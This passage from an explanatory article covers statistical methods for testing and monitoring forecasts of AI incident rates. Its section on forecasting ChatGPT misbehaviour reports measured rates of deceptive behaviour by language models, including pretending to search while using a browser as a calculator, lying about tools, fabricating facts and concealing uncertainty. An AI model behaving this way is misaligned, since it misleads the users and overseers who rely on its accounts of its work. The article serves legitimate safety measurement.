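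*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is a general property. For any event with a probability below one half, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score on average than any forecast more than twice the true probability. The penalty depends on the absolute size of the error, and when a risk is tiny, any underestimate of it is tiny too. *The problem with the Brier score* concludes from a similar example that the score is not a reliable way to choose the better of two forecasts.

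Both this score and the log score are proper, meaning that the true probability gets the best score on average. The correct forecast scores best in both columns of the table. Problems arise when every available forecast is wrong, as is usually the case.

The log score is the better choice for rare incidents because it depends on ratios, and a single incident is enough to rule out a forecast of zero. But it doesn't always penalize underestimates more than overestimates. In the table, a forecast ten times too low loses 14 points, while one ten times too high loses 67. An analyst who worries mainly about underestimating risk should also report O/E.

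Rescaling the Brier score does not help much. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) lists a version that compares the score with that of a model without covariates, where 1 is the best possible value. A model that gave both groups of the company's tasks exactly the right risk would score about 0.00004. The score is this low because individual incidents are hard to predict, so it is not evidence of poor calibration.

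### How many incidents a test needs

The precision of O/E, like that of an incident rate, depends on O, the number of observed incidents. If incidents are independent, an approximate 95% interval runs from O/E divided by exp(1.96/√O) to O/E multiplied by exp(1.96/√O). The last column assumes 10,000 tasks a week, as in the company's weekly record.

| Observed incidents | O/E known to within a factor of | Tasks at 4 incidents per 100,000 | Time |
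|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 250,000 | 25 weeks |
| 25 | 1.5 | 625,000 | 14 months |
| 100 | 1.2 | 2.5 million | nearly 5 years |
| 200 | 1.15 | 5 million | nearly 10 years |

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published medical models on samples of different sizes. They recommend validating a model on at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. Even 100 events would take the company longer to collect than most software versions last.

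A smaller test can detect only large errors, so a model that passes may still be wrong by a factor of two. Suppose the model predicts ten incidents and the company rejects it if the actual count falls outside 4 to 17, the range that chance would usually produce. The company will notice the error about 70% of the time if the true risk is twice the prediction, but only 27% of the time if it is half the prediction.

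Calibration curves need more data than O/E. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated Covid-19 model, each on 100 patients with about 43 events. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk on the curves ranged from about 0 to 30%. A common rule is to use 200 events and 200 non-events for a curve, but Riley and colleagues consider such rules only a starting point, because precision also depends on how widely the predictions are spread. They recommend calculating the sample size needed for each model.

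Checking risk groups separately also requires many incidents. If 100 incidents fall evenly into five groups, each group has 20, and its O/E is known only to within a factor of about 1.5. Collecting 100 incidents from tasks without write access would take five million such tasks. Clustering further increases the number of incidents needed. With the dispersion of 3.4 from the company's weekly record, about 340 incidents would provide as much information as 100 independent ones.

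### Why the test data must be new

A company could fit its model to a random half of its tasks and test it on the other half. This would reveal overfitting, but the two halves would share the same weeks, customers and software faults. If one fault caused six incidents in a single week, about three would be in each half, and the test would appear to confirm the model. Testing on data from a later period or a new site avoids this problem.

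Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that was poorly calibrated at a new site. Researchers developed this logistic model of coronary artery disease on 5,677 patients at 18 hospitals, where 31% had the disease. Other researchers then tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, where 44% had it. The model predicted too much disease in Innsbruck, even though the disease was more common there. The calibration intercept was −1.04, so the predicted odds were nearly three times too high, and the calibration slope was 0.63.

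Before it sees any outcomes, the company should also write down the predictions, the definition of an incident and the largest error it can accept. The acceptable error depends on the decision. An insurer with a 20% safety margin needs an O/E below 1.2, whereas a team deciding which of two tools to repair first may be able to accept an error of a factor of three.

### What existing tests measured

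The table lists the tests on AI records, including those described in earlier sections. In addition, 86% of the misuse forecasts by Jones and colleagues were within a factor of ten when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000.

| Forecast | What it predicted | New data | Measure of calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour | ChatGPT conversations after a release | Ratio of forecast to observed rate |
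| Jones and colleagues | Probability of rare harmful outputs | More queries from the same pool | Size of error, but not in real use |
| Jang | Crashes in a city left out of the fit | Four cities, one at a time | None, only a log score |
| Li, Krishnan and Padman | First wrong answer in a conversation | 140 other conversations | Brier score, possibly miscalculated |
| Poisson model of the AI Incident Database | Database entries per year | Three past years | Whether intervals contained the totals |

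Jang describes the crash model's predictions for new cities as well calibrated, but a log score alone cannot show calibration. Jang could easily have added the ratio of observed to expected crashes (O/E). For the model with one common rate, this ratio runs from about 0.4 in Phoenix to 1.9 in Austin, though errors in the mileage may explain much of that range.

Other published projections are hard to test. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) projects the number of incidents in the OECD's monitor to 2030. Its scenarios range from fewer incidents a month than when the study was written to more than 2,500, so almost any outcome would fit one of them.

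A forecast that extends a past trend can even change direction depending on whether the analyst dates incidents by when they happened or when they were reported. When Abraham and colleagues assigned vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database to the month in which they happened, a Poisson-type model showed the monthly number rising by about 44% every 37 months. When they used the month of the report, the trend was downward.

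### Forecasting ChatGPT's misbehaviour

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, did not use regression. They forecast the behaviour of a new model by running it on old conversations:

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the previous model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Have another model label each response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or invented facts.
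4. Use the share of labelled responses as the forecast.
5. After the release, label real responses in the same way and compare the rates.

The GPT-5.4 comparison used about 700,000 conversations from March 2026. The table shows nine of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 responses. "Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The O/E column is calculated from the published rates.

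| Misbehaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Observed | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
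| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 0.73 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 0.67 |

The forecasts were within a factor of two for 15 of the 20 categories. The total across all categories was 18% higher than forecast. The total for the 11 kinds of disallowed content was 41% higher, an error too large to be explained by chance.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale, across three releases. This shows that the method can distinguish common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour. The correlation is not evidence of calibration, because it would be the same if every forecast were ten times too low.

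When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between one model and the next, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But it did not clearly beat the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It had the better log score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average log score was slightly worse.

That average depends heavily on the most common kinds of misbehaviour. The error on fabricated facts alone was larger than the method's overall deficit, so the method would have performed better than the alternative without that category. For the same reason, the average gives little information about the rarest categories, which may include the most harmful.

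Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service. The researchers showed this by running GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. This should have reproduced its real rates, but in some categories it did not. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and improved the simulation after the release but before seeing the outcomes. They later found and corrected a copying error in one of the old rates, which had made their method look better than it was.

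The test is a limited measure of harm for two reasons. It counted misbehaviour whether or not anyone was hurt, and it used the same software to label the simulated and the real responses. If the software missed half of all harassment, it would do so in both sets, and O/E would hardly change.

The method also can't detect the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Importance sampling could help for particular queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports estimating probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

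Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on what their tools return. In a separate experiment with OpenAI's internal coding agents, a language model generated the tools' outputs. A second model compared real and simulated runs, and picked the simulated run as the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the first model had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and other records. A good forecast needs realistic tool outputs, but the experiment did not test a forecast against a later release.

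### What breaks calibration

A change in use harms calibration only if the model's covariates don't capture it. If the company grants write access to twice as many tasks, the model will predict twice as many incidents among them. But in the earlier breakdown in which live data explained all the risk, 60% of tasks with write access involved live data. If that share rose to 90%, the incident rate for tasks with write access would rise from 12 to 18 per 100,000, and a model with no covariate for live data would still predict 12.

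When Williams and colleagues replaced recent ChatGPT conversations with an unrepresentative public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. They also found that rates often varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed the model's instructions during those periods, so users may not have caused all of this variation.

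A software update can change the risk immediately, and it may also introduce a new kind of failure. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so no regression fitted to GPT-5's records could have estimated its rate.

Acting on a forecast can also make it look wrong. Suppose the company sees the prediction of 12 incidents per 100,000 tasks with write access and has staff review those tasks, which prevents 90% of the incidents. The observed rate falls to 1.2 per 100,000, so the forecast looks ten times too high, although it was right about what would have happened without the review.

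Refitting the model to the new record would make matters worse, because tasks with write access would appear safer than those without, whose rate is 2 per 100,000. If the company then ended the review to save money, the rate for tasks with write access would return to 12 per 100,000. To avoid this, the company should record the review as a covariate and count the incidents that reviewers prevented. It could also leave a small random share of tasks unreviewed, but only where an incident would do little harm.

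Attackers cause a different problem because they look for the conditions in which a system is weakest. Suppose an attack on the agent succeeds 50% of the time when a particular tool is active, which happens in 1% of tasks, and 1% of the time otherwise. If attackers choose tasks at random, about 1.5% of attacks succeed. Once they learn about the tool and attack only when it is active, 50% succeed. The number of successful attacks rises about 34-fold with the same software and the same number of attackers. A regression fitted to the earlier attacks would not predict this increase.

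### Correcting the intercept

If a model is wrong by roughly the same factor everywhere, the analyst can repair it by changing only the intercept. Suppose the model expected 12 incidents and 3 occurred. The correction is:

log(O/E) = log(3/12) = −1.39

Adding −1.39 to the intercept divides every predicted risk by four.

Three incidents are too few to justify the full correction. The exact 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true ratio could be from 0.05 to 0.73. The risk is probably lower than predicted, but perhaps by only a quarter.

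An analyst can shrink the correction by adding a prior record in which the model was right, with *c* incidents expected and *c* observed:

corrected ratio = (c + 3) / (c + 12)

| Prior record, c | Corrected ratio | Added to the intercept | New estimate with write access, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shrinkage) | 0.25 | −1.39 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −1.18 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 0.44 | −0.83 | 5.3 |
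| 12 | 0.63 | −0.47 | 7.5 |

The more accurate the model's earlier forecasts were, the larger *c* should be. Setting *c* to 4 means assuming a 95% prior probability that the true ratio is between about 0.3 and 2.2.

Before changing anything, the company should find out why there were so few incidents. If customers had stopped reporting them, the correction would make every future forecast leave out unreported incidents. If staff had prevented them, the correction would repeat the mistake described above.

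A new intercept doesn't correct the slope. Van Calster and colleagues suggest starting with the intercept and refitting all the coefficients only if the new sample is relatively large. Either way, the corrected model needs to be tested on data that weren't used to correct it. The same applies to the FLIC method of Puhr and colleagues, which re-estimates the intercept on the data used to fit the model.

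### Watching for a change

A company that waits for 100 incidents before checking its model will learn about a change years too late. If it instead ran an ordinary significance test every week, it would eventually get a false alarm, because each test adds another chance of one.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is designed for repeated checking. The analyst chooses an increase worth detecting, such as a doubling of the rate, and updates a running total each week:

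new total = max(0, old total + y log R − (R − 1) μ)

Here *y* is the number of incidents that week, μ is the number the model expected, and R is the factor of increase to detect. The company expects 0.4 incidents a week. With R = 2, each incident adds 0.69 to the total and each week subtracts 0.4. Each week's net change measures how much better a doubled rate explains that week's count than the predicted rate does. The total can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't hide a later rise.

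The company investigates when the total passes a limit. A low limit gives early warnings but many false alarms. The table gives approximate averages for the company's rate, assuming that incidents are independent.

| Limit | Time between false alarms | Delay in detecting a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 9 weeks |
| 3 | 3 years | 15 weeks |
| 4 | 10 years | 21 weeks |
| 5 | 29 years | 27 weeks |

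The choice depends on how the cost of an investigation compares with the harm from the extra incidents. During a 15-week delay at the doubled rate, the company would have about 12 incidents instead of 6.

Clusters of incidents cause extra alarms. The week with six incidents in the company's record would add 3.8 to the total, enough by itself to pass a limit of 3. That alarm would also be worth investigating, but investigators would find one fault and no general rise in risk.

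A second chart can watch for a fall in the rate. With R = ½, each week without a reported incident adds 0.2 to the total, so 15 such weeks in a row would bring it to 3. If the model were right and every incident were reported, the chance of seeing no incidents in a particular 15-week stretch would be only 0.25%. A long run without reports is therefore a good reason to check whether the reporting system still works.

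The delay is shorter for more frequent events. With the 100 near misses per incident from the earlier example, the company could set the limit at 10 and detect a doubling of near misses in about four days, with a false alarm only once in several decades. The increase in near misses is evidence about incidents only if the ratio between the two is stable.

Updates limit what incident monitoring can achieve. If the company releases a new version every month, a 15-week delay covers three or four versions, and the alarm does not show which of them raised the risk. The company could restart the total with each release, but it would then usually replace a version before the chart could detect a doubling of its risk.
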